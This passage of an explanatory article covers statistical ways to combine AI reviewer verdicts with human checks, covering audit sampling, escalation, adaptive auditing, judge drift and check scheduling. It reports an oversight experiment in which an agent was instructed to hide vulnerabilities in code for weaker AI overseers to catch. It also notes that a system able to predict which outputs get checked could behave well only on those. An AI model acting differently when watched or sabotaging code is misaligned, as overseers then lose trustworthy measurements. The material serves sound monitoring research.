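
This simple prediction hardly improves precision, because about 46% of the flagged outputs are good. Predicting 0.46 for a flagged output and 0.97 for a passed one works better, and the operator can estimate both figures from the checks. The table compares the methods in this illustration.

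| Method, with the same 400 random checks | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| Correcting the pass rate | ±3.7 points |
| Counting human verdicts only | ±2.6 points |
| Two-stage estimate, AI verdicts at face value | ±2.6 points |
| Two-stage estimate, predictions fitted to the checks | ±2.1 points |

Fitting the predictions adds some uncertainty that the table doesn't include. This uncertainty should be small even with only about 31 faulty outputs among the checks, but with a few dozen checks in total it could cancel the gain.

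The saving depends on *R*², the squared correlation between the prediction and the human verdict. This is a different quantity from the error correlation ρ between two reviewers. Suppose that *n*\* checks would give the desired precision without any AI verdicts. Solving the paper's variance equation for the number of checks needed with them gives

n = n\* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n\*/N)

If *n*\* is 200 and *R*² is 0.7, 2,000 AI ratings reduce the human ratings needed to 65. With only 400 AI ratings, 100 human ratings are enough. However many AI ratings there are, the number of human ratings needed cannot fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here. More AI ratings help very little when *R*² is low. For *n*\* = 100 and *R*² = 0.1, doubling them from 200 to 400 lowers the human ratings needed only from 95 to 92, whereas at *R*² = 0.8 it lowers them from 33 to 25. A stream of 100,000 outputs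 has enough AI verdicts to put the requirement practically at its minimum.

These results are calculated from the formula, not measured, and they assume that the operator already knows *R*², usually from a pilot study. If the pilot suggests an *R*² of 0.7, the operator might plan 120 checks instead of 400. But if the true value is 0.33, those 120 checks are equivalent to only about 180 purely human ones. The paper recommends planning with a deliberately low *R*².

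People can save a few more human ratings by checking a larger share of the outputs where the AI predicts human verdicts poorly. In one of the paper's examples, with 500 items in each of two groups and *R*² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best split needs 94 human ratings, compared with about 101 if people check both groups at the same rate. The largest saving among the splits the paper considers is 12.9%.

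### Why AI verdicts can often save at most half the checks

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that AI verdicts often cannot save more than half of the human labels. It first shows that when humans label a random sample, an unbiased method that adds only the AI verdicts can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *R*²). The two-stage estimate with well-chosen predictions reaches this limit when AI verdicts are plentiful, so another such method could not save more labels.

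The second result limits *R*² to at most 0.5, and therefore the factor to at most two, when verdicts are pass or flag and the AI reviewers' overall accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the share of good outputs. Accuracy no higher than that share means the reviewers make at least as many errors as the system they review.

A stream with 2,000 faults among 100,000 outputs shows why. Suppose the reviewers make at least 2,000 errors. Each missed fault is one error and the rest are false alarms, so there are at least as many false alarms as caught faults. At least half of the flags are therefore wrong. In the best case, the reviewers catch all 2,000 faults and also flag 2,000 good outputs. *R*² is then 0.49, and the operator saves just under half of the human checks.

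Most reviewers would save much less on such a stream. The table gives illustrative results for four cases in which counting by humans alone would take 400 checks. The third case uses the accuracies from Jarmak's example.

| Good outputs in the stream | Accuracy on good outputs | Accuracy on faulty outputs | Overall accuracy | R² | Human checks needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 92.3% | 95% | 70% | 93.1% | 0.33 | 267 |
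| 98% | 95% | 70% | 94.5% | 0.14 | 344 |
| 98% | 85% | 80% | 84.9% | 0.06 | 376 |
| 98% | 99.5% | 90% | 99.3% | 0.70 | 120 |

When faults are rare, even reviewers with a low false-alarm rate flag far more correct outputs than faulty ones. Only the reviewers with 99.3% overall accuracy make fewer than half as many errors as the system, and only they save more than half of the human checks.

AI reviewers can agree with humans most of the time without reducing the number of human checks needed. If reviewers flagged 2% of outputs at random in a stream with 2% faults, they would agree with the human verdict 96% of the time, and their pass rate would be exactly right. But *R*² would be zero, and the operator would still need all 400 checks. The operator couldn't rely on the pass rate either, because only human checks could show that it was right.

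Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest possible saving for several models on two benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of chatbot answers. The saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on the exam questions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the proof does not depend on which models an operator uses.

The limit rises when the reviewers make fewer errors than the system. If they make ε times as many errors, with ε below 1, the factor can reach 2/ε. Reviewers are most likely to make fewer errors when checking an output is much easier than producing it, or when strong models review a weak one. A similar limit holds if the reviewers give graded scores instead of pass or flag, but Dorner and colleagues prove it only for the two-stage estimate, not for every unbiased method.

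The proof also does not cover methods that use the content of the outputs, or audits that choose outputs based on earlier results. Sampling separately from different groups of outputs could also help, although in Dorner and colleagues' experiments with strong models it rarely raised the saving above a factor of two.

The limit applies only to the number of human checks needed to measure the share of good outputs. On the stream with 2% faults, reviewers that correctly judge 95% of good outputs and 70% of faulty ones save only 56 of 400 checks, but they still flag 1,400 of the 2,000 faults each week.

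## Which outputs to send to humans

People find the most faults by checking what the AI reviewers flagged, but they learn nothing from those checks about the faults that the reviewers passed. The earlier reviewers that correctly judge 95% of good outputs and 70% of faulty ones would flag 1,400 of the 2,000 weekly faults, along with 4,900 good outputs. Checking all 6,300 would take 630 hours, but the running example has only 40. In that time, people could check 400 flagged outputs and find about 89 faults, compared with eight in a random audit of 400 outputs.

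The remaining 600 faults are among the 93,700 outputs that the reviewers passed. Humans never see these faults through escalation, but they would find two or three by auditing 400 outputs at random. If a new kind of fault appeared that every reviewer missed, the escalated outputs would look the same as before.

A broader escalation rule narrows this gap but can't close it. Even if an operator escalated every output that at least one reviewer flagged, people would see none of the outputs that every reviewer passed. In the earlier illustration with correlated errors, five reviewers unanimously passed between 118 and 200 faults a week. Escalation would find none of these, while a weekly random audit of 400 outputs would find only one every one to two weeks on average.

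Checks should also be unpredictable to the reviewed system, because a system that can tell which outputs people will check could behave well only on those.

### Using both kinds of check in one estimate

An operator can combine the two kinds of check in one estimate if every output had a known chance of being checked. The operator weights each checked output by one divided by that chance, so one that had a 1% chance of being checked counts as 100 outputs.

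Suppose people check 200 outputs drawn at random from the 6,300 flagged ones and 200 drawn at random from the 93,700 passed ones. Each flagged output that they check stands for 6,300/200 = 31.5 outputs, and each passed one stands for 468.5. If they find 44 faults in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is

44 × 31.5 + 1 × 468.5 ≈ 1,855 faults, or 1.9% of the stream

Without the weights, the operator would see 45 faults in 400 checks and conclude that 11% of outputs are faulty, when the true figure is 2%.

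The table compares four ways to divide 400 checks in this illustration. The margins use a normal approximation, which is rough here because people find few faults among the passed outputs.

| Division of the 400 checks | Flagged outputs checked | Passed outputs checked | Faults found | 95% margin on the fault rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random audit | 25 | 375 | 8 | ±1.3 points |
| Most precise division | 104 | 296 | 25 | ±1.0 point |
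| Half and half | 200 | 200 | 46 | ±1.1 points |
| Flagged outputs only | 400 | 0 | 89 | No estimate possible |

The half-and-half division finds almost six times as many faults as the random audit and also measures the fault rate more precisely. But the estimate becomes less precise when very few checks go to the passed outputs. With 390 checks on flagged outputs and ten on passed ones, each of those ten represents 9,370 outputs. A single fault among them would add 9,370 to the estimated number of faults, and the margin of error grows to about ±4.6 points.

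Escalation by a fixed rule fits the same scheme. If people check everything the rule sends them, each of those outputs had a 100% chance of being checked and counts once. Outputs outside the rule still need some chance of being checked, because weighting can't correct for outputs that had none. The weights also fail if people pick whatever looks interesting from a long queue, since nobody then knows each output's chance of being checked.

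### Adaptive auditing

The most precise division in the table follows a rule from the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The rate at which people check each group should be proportional to the standard deviation of the human verdicts in it. If a share *p* of a group's outputs is faulty, this standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.42 for the flagged outputs and 0.08 for the passed ones. A flagged output should therefore be about five times as likely to be checked as a passed one.

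An operator doesn't know these figures at the start. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, describe a procedure that learns them during the audit, for single outputs instead of whole groups:

1. People check outputs at a uniform rate until they have about 30 human labels.
2. A statistical model uses those labels to predict the human verdict on each new output from the AI judges' scores and other known features. It also estimates how uncertain that prediction is.
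3. The chance of a check is proportional to that uncertainty, scaled so that the average matches the budget, and never falls below a fixed floor.
4. A random draw with that chance decides whether a person checks the output. As labels accumulate, the model is refitted.

To estimate the share of good outputs, the procedure compares the AI scores of the checked outputs with those of the whole stream and adjusts for any imbalance. The interval around the estimate stays valid however often the operator looks at it. For each candidate value of the share, the procedure tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. At the true value the game is fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The interval contains every value against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 times the stake.

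This means the operator can check the interval every day and stop as soon as it is narrow enough, but the interval is wider as a result. In a simulation with about 2,000 human labels, it was 5.4 percentage points wide, compared with 3.4 points for an ordinary interval calculated only once, at the end.

### Why the estimate doesn't depend on good judges

Outputs are chosen for human checks at random, with known probabilities, so the AI predictions cancel on average, as in the two-stage estimate described earlier. This keeps the estimate valid even if all the judges share the same error. Gao and colleagues prove that this still holds when the probability of a check depends on everything seen so far, as long as it never depends on the unseen human verdict and never falls below the floor.

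The simulations use 10,000 items, half of them positive, and three AI judges. The table shows the results for ordinary 95% intervals, averaged over 500 runs. The last column is my own calculation, added for comparison.

| Audit rate | Human labels | Intervals containing the true value | Width, adaptive audit | Width, random audit with AI predictions | Width, human verdicts alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
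| 5% | 500 | 94.6% | 7.0 points | 7.4 points | 8.8 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 95.6% | 4.9 points | 5.2 points | 6.2 points |
| 15% | 1,500 | 94.8% | 3.9 points | 4.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 20% | 2,000 | 95.4% | 3.4 points | 3.7 points | 4.4 points |

The adaptive audit had a modest advantage over the random one, equivalent to roughly 10–16% fewer human labels. The savings were somewhat larger for the intervals that allow constant monitoring. On real votes between chatbot answers, the procedure needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

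At an audit rate of 20%, Gao and colleagues also made all three judges respond in the wrong direction, on about 8% of items, to a factor that influenced the human verdict. The intervals still contained the true value at least as often as they should. The same was true when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82.

The overall rate can be correct even if people haven't found the shared failure. The procedure sends people the outputs whose verdicts it can't predict. An output with a new kind of fault that every reviewer passes looks safe, so people check it only at the floor rate. If a new fault affects 100 outputs a week, random audits at 0.4% would find one every two and a half weeks on average. With a floor of 0.1%, finding the first would take about ten weeks. An operator who worries about faults that all the reviewers miss should set the floor close to the average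 rate and accept a slightly wider interval.

In the simulation, choosing outputs by how much the AI judges disagreed needed markedly more labels than choosing them at random. This seems to conflict with the evidence that disagreement among AI reviewers marks hard cases. But the simulated judges' scores hardly depended on the feature that made some items hard to predict, so their disagreement could not have pointed to those items. The result shows only that disagreement can be a poor guide. An operator can check whether it is a good guide for their own system by comparing human verdicts on disputed and undisputed outputs.

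The guarantee also assumes that the human labels contain no errors and that the stream doesn't change over time. Gao and colleagues leave both problems to later work.

### Letting feedback set the threshold

So far the operator has chosen a budget and accepted the resulting precision. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* instead has the operator choose a tolerable rate of bad actions, and a feedback rule adjusts how cautious the system has to be.

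An AI agent proposes several actions and gives each a score *U* for usefulness. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or deferring. Several weaker AI overseers also score every action. The penalty Δ for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between their score for that action and their score for the fallback. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

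U − λΔ

The number λ sets how much the overseers' concern counts. At zero the agent does what it likes, and at a high enough value it always takes the fallback. After each action, the system learns whether the action was bad (ℓ = 1) or not (ℓ = 0) and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the target rate and η is a step size. With a 5% target, a bad action raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 harmless actions offset one bad one. If more than one action in 20 is bad, λ keeps rising and the system becomes more cautious.

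The proof of the guarantee starts from the fact that, at any time, λ has risen from its starting value λ₀ by η times the surplus of bad actions over the target. λ can't rise forever, because above some value λ̄ the agent always takes the fallback, which is safe by assumption and lowers λ. The surplus is therefore at most (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 actions. If this bound is six, the rate of bad actions after 300 actions is at most two percentage points above the target. The proof holds even if the tasks change.

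*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tested the method on 300 programming tasks. In half of the tasks, on average, the agent was instructed to include a hidden vulnerability in its most thorough solution. The table shows the share of tasks in which the system chose a vulnerable solution, with GPT-5.4 as the agent and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the overseers.

| Target rate | 1 overseer | 2 overseers | 3 overseers | 5 overseers | 7 overseers | 10 overseers |
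| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 16.8% | 16.1% | 15.5% | 15.1% | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 20.7% | 20.1% | 19.7% | 19.5% | 19.4% |

At the 5% target, using ten overseers instead of one reduced vulnerable solutions from about 21 to 14 in 300 tasks. Even one overseer kept the rate fairly close to the target, because the feedback makes up for weak overseers by raising λ.

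The method also kept the rate of vulnerable solutions at 6.1%, against a 5% target, when the share of tasks with a planted vulnerability jumped from 20% to 80%. The rate rose to 18.2% with a majority vote whose threshold was repeatedly refitted to all past results.

Meeting the target is little evidence of how good the overseers are, since a system can always meet it by using the fallback, which makes the system less useful. In the main experiment, with a Claude agent and ten overseers, the agent solved 29.0% of tasks without oversight and 14.3% at a 5% target. Always using the fallback, a quick minimal solution, would have solved 12.0%.

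In a simpler version of the experiment, the fallback was to defer. The system deferred on 66% of tasks at a 5% target and on 21% at a 20% target. If each deferral went to a person, a low target would mean a very large human workload.

### The feedback this requires

The guarantee assumes that someone finds out after every action whether it was bad. In the experiments this was easy, because the researchers knew which solutions had a planted vulnerability. In the running example, someone would have to check all 100,000 outputs.

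The proof still works, with a weaker bound, if the feedback is late or noisy. A delay of up to *D* actions adds at most *D* bad actions to the surplus, and random errors that cancel on average matter less over time. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so if an AI judge supplies the feedback and misses half of the bad actions, a system that appears to hold the rate of bad actions at 5% actually has a rate of 10%.

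An operator could instead check a random share of actions, as in an audit, and weight each bad action found by 1 divided by the probability of a check. The feedback would then be right on average, but at a check rate of 0.4%, each bad action found would count as 250. With a 5% target, λ would jump each time and take about 5,000 actions to come back down. A much smaller step size would reduce the jumps but also slow the system's response.

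*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists sparse labels as a limitation and says that its method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls only a long-run rate. The method is most promising where the outcome of nearly every action is easy to learn, for example when automatic tests or customer complaints reveal most failures.

### How much escalation a reliability target needs

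When people review everything a system escalates, the amount of review depends heavily on how well the system can distinguish its good work from its bad. *READY or Not* measured this for 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence in it. Verdicts below a confidence threshold went to human review, and the rest stood unchecked.

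If *c* is the share of verdicts that stand, *a* their accuracy, and *a*ₕ the accuracy of human review, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × aₕ

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but they needed different amounts of human review to qualify at a reliability of 76%. GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

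Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to its errors than GPT-5.4's. *READY or Not* set each threshold on half of the cases, aiming for 81% to leave a safety margin, and tested it on the other half. By a rough calculation, people reviewing cases at random would have had to check 48–49% of either agent's cases to reach 81%. Selecting cases by confidence reduced that share by about nine percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5.

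Some agents also report few distinct confidence values, which limits the choice of threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five in all its reports, so an operator can set its review rate at only a handful of levels.

All these figures assume that human reviewers are right 90% of the time, and no one carried out actual reviews. This assumption matters more when an arrangement relies more on people. If human accuracy were 80%, reliability at the same thresholds would fall by 3.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Sonnet 5. The assumption also limits reliability to 90%, since the AI verdicts that weren't sent to humans were less than 90% accurate at every threshold.

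The amount of review needed rises steeply as human accuracy falls. The table shows our own calculation, which assumes an agent that is right on 72.5% of cases, a target of 81%, and cases sent to review at random.

| Accuracy of human review | Share of cases that people must review |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 31% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 85% | 68% |
| 81% | 100% |
| Below 81% | Target out of reach |

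Selecting cases by confidence would lower most of these figures, but it tends to send people the hardest cases, on which they are probably less accurate than usual. *READY or Not* therefore recommends reporting the lowest human accuracy at which a threshold would still qualify. An operator can then compare that figure with people's actual accuracy on escalated cases.

Operators also need to measure the accuracy of verdicts accepted without escalation, which escalated cases can't show. *READY or Not* could calculate this accuracy because all 750 cases came with a reference verdict. In operation, only random checks of accepted work can show whether an agent's confident verdicts are still as accurate as when the operator set the threshold.

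## How long a human check stays valid

A person's verdict on an output stays valid until the standard for a good output changes, but drift can make an operator's conclusions from that verdict outdated much sooner. If human checks in March showed that the AI reviewers caught 70% of faults, they may catch a different share by June.

### Where drift comes from

A reviewer changes most abruptly when the model behind it is replaced. The operator may not know this has happened, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effect of a new version by having old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals.

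| Version change | Shift in the average score | Proposals in the top 30% that changed | Part of that change beyond the model's own noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, which could be chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column accounts for the changes in ranking that occur even when the same version scores everything twice. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the same kind of proposals, so an operator can't assume that newer judges are always stricter or always more lenient.

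The average can also be a poor summary. The newer Gemma was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could fix its scores. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each.

Edits to the prompt also cause drift, and their effect depends on the model. When Zhang and Yang reworded the scoring prompt without changing its meaning, the new Mistral's scores spread out again somewhat, while the old version's hardly changed. A prompt tested with one version of a model therefore needs testing again with the next.

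Even if nobody changes the reviewers, the stream may start to contain new kinds of output, though not always quickly. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge of short texts that explain recommendations to users. Each week people rated about 300 of these texts, with extra weight on newly added titles, where drift seemed most likely. The judge stayed within its set range in every weekly sample during a large online test, so nobody had to retune it. The range was fairly generous, since it allowed the judge to score up to two standard deviations below the average human rater.

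Reviewers can also pass errors on to one another, which adds drift from inside the panel.

### When the reviewed models outgrow their judges

Better models make different mistakes, and a judge trained on older models' answers may not recognise them. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the judging task. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. The researchers trained some judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, then tested them on answers from stronger models, which solved 42–50%.

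All nine combinations of judge model and training method lost accuracy on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. When the judges were trained on the stronger models' answers instead, their accuracy on those answers rose by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

A mismatch between the training answers and the test answers explains the loss better than the difficulty of spotting stronger models' mistakes does. In eight of the nine combinations, judges trained on strong answers did worse on weak answers than on strong ones. If difficulty were the only cause, they should have done better on the weak answers.

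For the three models Singh and colleagues tested, training the older judges further on newer answers reduced the loss from moving to stronger answers from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points. New questions were often a bigger problem than new answers. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training, by up to about ten points.

The study used judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters and models from 2024 and early 2025. It simulated the passage of time by switching from weak to strong models, so it doesn't show how many months a judge stays reliable. A large general-purpose model that works from a prompt may also age differently from a small, specially trained one. Still, an upgrade to the reviewed system seems a good reason to check the reviewers again, even if they haven't changed.

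### What old human verdicts can still show

Old human labels remain useful for detecting changes in the AI reviewer. In Li's *Who Drifted* (2026), people label a fixed set of items before monitoring starts. The current reviewer then scores one of these items at regular intervals, between new outputs. Changes in the reviewed system can't affect the fixed items, so if the gap between the reviewer's scores and the human labels shifts, the reviewer must have changed.

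Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another during monitoring to simulate a silent update. The method detected a change in the judge in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it also changed the scores of new outputs, making the product look worse. The method attributes the change to the judge if the fixed items raise an alarm before the product scores do, or within a set waiting period afterwards. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, it was right in 110 of 120 runs. In a second set of tests, on summaries, the stricter prompt shifted the scores further and the method was right every time.

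Frequent checks of the fixed items risk false alarms. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li avoids this with the kind of betting test described earlier, which stays valid no matter how often someone checks the results.

Zhang and Yang propose a similar test for an operator about to switch to a new version. The old and new versions score a small set of items of known quality, which takes about 200 calls to the models and no new human work. If more than half of the new scores fall on one value, the operator shouldn't use the new version. If the items have changed order by more than noise would explain, the operator should rescore everything or keep the old version. If only the average has moved, recalibration may be enough. Zhang and Yang settled on these proposed thresholds after seeing some of their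 data. On the GPT models, the small set showed the right direction but put the shift at 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 in the larger set.

A fixed set can't reveal a new kind of fault, because it contains no examples of one. It also fails when the standard changes. After the refund policy change described earlier, the old labels would have been wrong, and reviewers that still followed the old policy would have matched them perfectly. Operators therefore need people to check current outputs as well.

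### The best interval when drift is random

*Reliability of AI Agents* derives a formula for how often to collect fresh checks. Suppose people carry out a round of checks every *h* weeks and each round costs *c*. Between rounds, the system's reliability follows a random walk, moving up or down each week by an unpredictable amount with variance *q*. The variances of independent moves add up, so *s* weeks after a round, the operator's estimate of reliability has an error variance of

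P₀ + qs

where *P*₀ is the error variance that remains just after a round.

The model assumes that the cost of acting on a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error. This is plausible if a small error leads to a nearly correct decision and a large error to a badly wrong one. Let κ be the weekly cost of each unit of error variance. Over an interval, *qs* averages *qh*/2, so the average weekly cost of checks and errors together is

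c/h + κ(P₀ + qh/2)

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. If *P*₀ hardly depends on *h*, the cost is lowest where c/h² = κq/2, which gives

h\* = √(2c/(κq))

For example, suppose a round costs $1,000 and κq is $80, so each week without a check adds $80 to the weekly cost of relying on old results. The best interval is √(2,000/80) = 5 weeks. If the drift variance is four times as large, the interval falls to 2.5 weeks.

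Volume has the same effect, because κ is proportional to the number of outputs per week and to the cost of a failure. If four times as many outputs depend on the same estimate, an error in it does four times the damage, and the best interval again falls from 5 weeks to 2.5. The frequency of checks should therefore grow with the square root of the drift variance and with the square root of the volume. Because *q* is a variance, doubling the size of a typical weekly move quadruples it and so doubles the frequency.

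At the best interval, checks and drift cost the same. In the example, checks cost $1,000/5 = $200 a week, and drift costs $80 × 5/2 = $200 a week. An operator that spends far less on checks than it loses to drift is probably checking too rarely.

The interval doesn't have to be exact, because checking half or twice as often as is best costs only 25% more. Checking every ten weeks would cost $100 a week for checks and $400 for drift, or $500 in total, compared with $400 at the best interval of five weeks. Checking every two and a half weeks would also cost $500.

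Sampling error matters more when faults are rare. In the running example, a round of 400 random checks measures the 2% fault rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If the fault rate typically drifts by 0.2 points a week, it takes about 12 weeks of drift to add as much variance as the sampling error of one round. The simple formula doesn't hold in this case, because *P*₀ depends strongly on *h*. If *R* is the sampling variance of a round, the exact expression is

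P₀ = [√((qh)² + 4qhR) − qh] / 2

With the same costs as before, the best interval then drops from five weeks to about 3.5. Shorter intervals help here because the operator can combine several noisy rounds into one estimate.

The formula also assumes that people act on what they find. If no finding would lead them to change the system or its reviewers, rounds would be worthless however often they took place.

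### Steady drift and sudden faults

The same method gives formulas for two other kinds of drift, which serve here as illustrations.

Suppose first that reliability declines by a constant amount *d* each week, and the operator keeps using the last measurement without allowing for the trend. After *s* weeks the estimate is off by *ds*, which costs κd²s² a week. The average over an interval is κd²h²/3. Minimising c/h + κd²h²/3 gives

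h\* = (3c/(2κd²))^(1/3)

Now suppose that reliability stays constant until something breaks. Such faults arrive at random at a rate of λ per week, and each costs *L* a week until the next round finds it. A fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the average cost is c/h + λLh/2, and

h\* = √(2c/(λL))

Acheson Duncan analysed a similar case in 1956. He worked out the most economical way to use control charts, on which factories plot samples from a production process to see whether it has gone wrong. *Reliability of AI Agents* credits him with the underlying logic and extends it from sudden changes in a process to gradual drift.

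The table uses a round cost of $1,000 and sets the other values so that all three formulas start at five weeks.

| Kind of drift | Average weekly cost of drift | Values for a five-week interval | Best interval at four times the volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | κqh/2 | κq = $80 | 2.5 weeks |
| Steady | κd²h²/3 | κd² = $12 | 3.1 weeks |
| Sudden faults | λLh/2 | One fault every 25 weeks, costing $2,000 a week | 2.5 weeks |

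The square-root rule for volume holds for random drift and for sudden faults whose harm grows with volume. Under steady drift, the frequency of human checks grows only with the cube root of volume, but it grows faster than the square root of the rate of decline, *d*. Doubling *d* cuts the interval between checks from five weeks to 3.1, and quadrupling it cuts the interval to two.

The formula for sudden faults optimistically assumes that the next round always finds the fault. As shown earlier, 400 random checks have about a one-in-three chance of finding a fault that affects one output in a thousand. With that chance of detection, the best interval in the example drops from five weeks to about 2.2 weeks, and the average fault still lasts about five and a half weeks. An operator might do better with larger rounds, or with an alarm that prompts people to check before the next round is due.

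### Measured drift in a deployed agent

*Reliability of AI Agents* also estimates a drift rate from a real deployment. An AI agent conducted job interviews by voice and video, and human reviewers scored 2,611 of the recordings between March and August 2026, in 14 batches roughly two weeks apart. They used a rubric with nine categories, such as delays before replies, interruptions and audio quality.

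The agent's average score on this rubric moved by about 0.09 standard deviations in a typical week (95% interval 0.04 to 0.18), excluding movement at the three dates when the firm released changes to the agent. If the firm had stopped checking after the last batch and released nothing new, then after about five weeks the uncertainty in its estimate would have matched the largest change seen around a release, and the firm could no longer have ruled out a change of that size.

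The five-week figure is very imprecise, with an uncertainty interval of 1 to 21 weeks. The best time between checks also depends on the cost of a round and the damage from errors, which the study didn't have, so the figure's match with the five weeks in the worked example is a coincidence. The firm paid its raters about $7,800 a month, or $1,800 a week. By the formula, two weeks was the best interval between batches only if drift between them also cost the firm about $1,800 a week. Even if an operator knew both costs exactly, uncertainty in the drift rate would leave the best interval uncertain by a factor of about four.

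The score also drifted in a few steps rather than smoothly: one around the April release, one around the late-July releases, and one in late May that matched no release. Apart from the late-May step, the movement outside the releases was consistent with no drift. The formula for sudden faults may therefore describe this agent better than the random walk does. But one unexplained step in about five months is very little evidence of how often such steps occur.

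The late-May step could have come from a change outside the firm's code records, an unannounced update by the model's vendor or a shift in who was being interviewed. The data aren't enough to tell which. Whatever the cause, a firm that checked only after its own releases would probably have missed a large part of the movement.

The study measured an interviewing agent that people rated. The study's method should also apply to AI reviewers, whose accuracy can change in steps too, but the drift rate it found may not. An operator would have to estimate *q* from repeated human checks of their own reviewers.

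### When the human raters change

When a new human rater joins, the change in scores can look like drift. In the interview study, two reviewers scored recordings from the same batches, and one gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower on average. The same reviewer averaged lower in every batch, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations.

The stricter reviewer joined in late May, just as the agent was improving. The raw average score barely changed, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. Adjusted for who did the scoring, the average rose by 0.10 standard deviations a month. A firm that looked only at the raw scores would have missed the improvement.

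A single correction for each reviewer isn't enough, because a reviewer's strictness depends on what they are judging. The two reviewers differed by 1.40 standard deviations on delays, where they had to decide how long a pause was too long, but hardly at all on whether the video froze. The reviewer who was stricter overall flagged fewer critical failures. Clear rules for borderline cases would probably reduce such differences more than adjusting the totals.

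An operator needs some overlap between raters to tell a change in the raters from a change in the system. *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends that at least one person score part of every batch and that two people score a share of the same outputs. It treats a new version of an AI judge as a new rater. An operator who replaces a reviewer model can therefore run both versions on the same outputs for a while and measure the difference, as Zhang and Yang did. Overlap can't reveal a shift that all the raters share, so if they all slowly become more lenient, the system will appear to improve.

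### Spacing checks within one long task

The formulas so far apply to a stream of separate outputs, where each round takes about the same effort. Within one long task, such as writing a report or building a website, later checks take more effort because there is more to read. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) work out where to place a fixed number of checks in such a task.

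In one model, an AI agent completes a task in *T* stages without fully knowing what the person wants. At *K* of these stages, the person reviews all the work so far, and the agent revises it and continues with a better idea of the goal. The expected error in each new piece of work grows with the number of stages since the last review. Each review reduces the error in the work it covers to a fixed fraction of what it was. The best schedule minimises the total error plus the cost of the reviews.

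If checks cost almost nothing, the best schedule spaces them nearly evenly. The expected error grows with each stage since the last check, so lengthening one gap adds more error than shortening the others saves. If later checks cost more than earlier ones, Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between checks should never get shorter as the task goes on. The best schedule is then somewhat uneven, because moving a check earlier makes it cheaper.

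Luo and Ding give an example of a ten-stage task with three checks, where a review removes 80% of the error and the cost of review is moderate. The best times to check are after stages 1, 4 and 9. If the cost of reviewing rises steeply enough, the checks should instead come after stages 1, 2 and 3, leaving the last seven stages unreviewed.

Luo and Ding tested several schedules on two kinds of task, using a language model in place of the person. A model also scored the results from 1 to 10.

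| Checks after stages | Gaps | Quality of 40 related-work sections | Text to review, in tokens | Quality of 10 web pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Equal | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | Growing | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | Growing | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | Nearly equal | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | Shrinking | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

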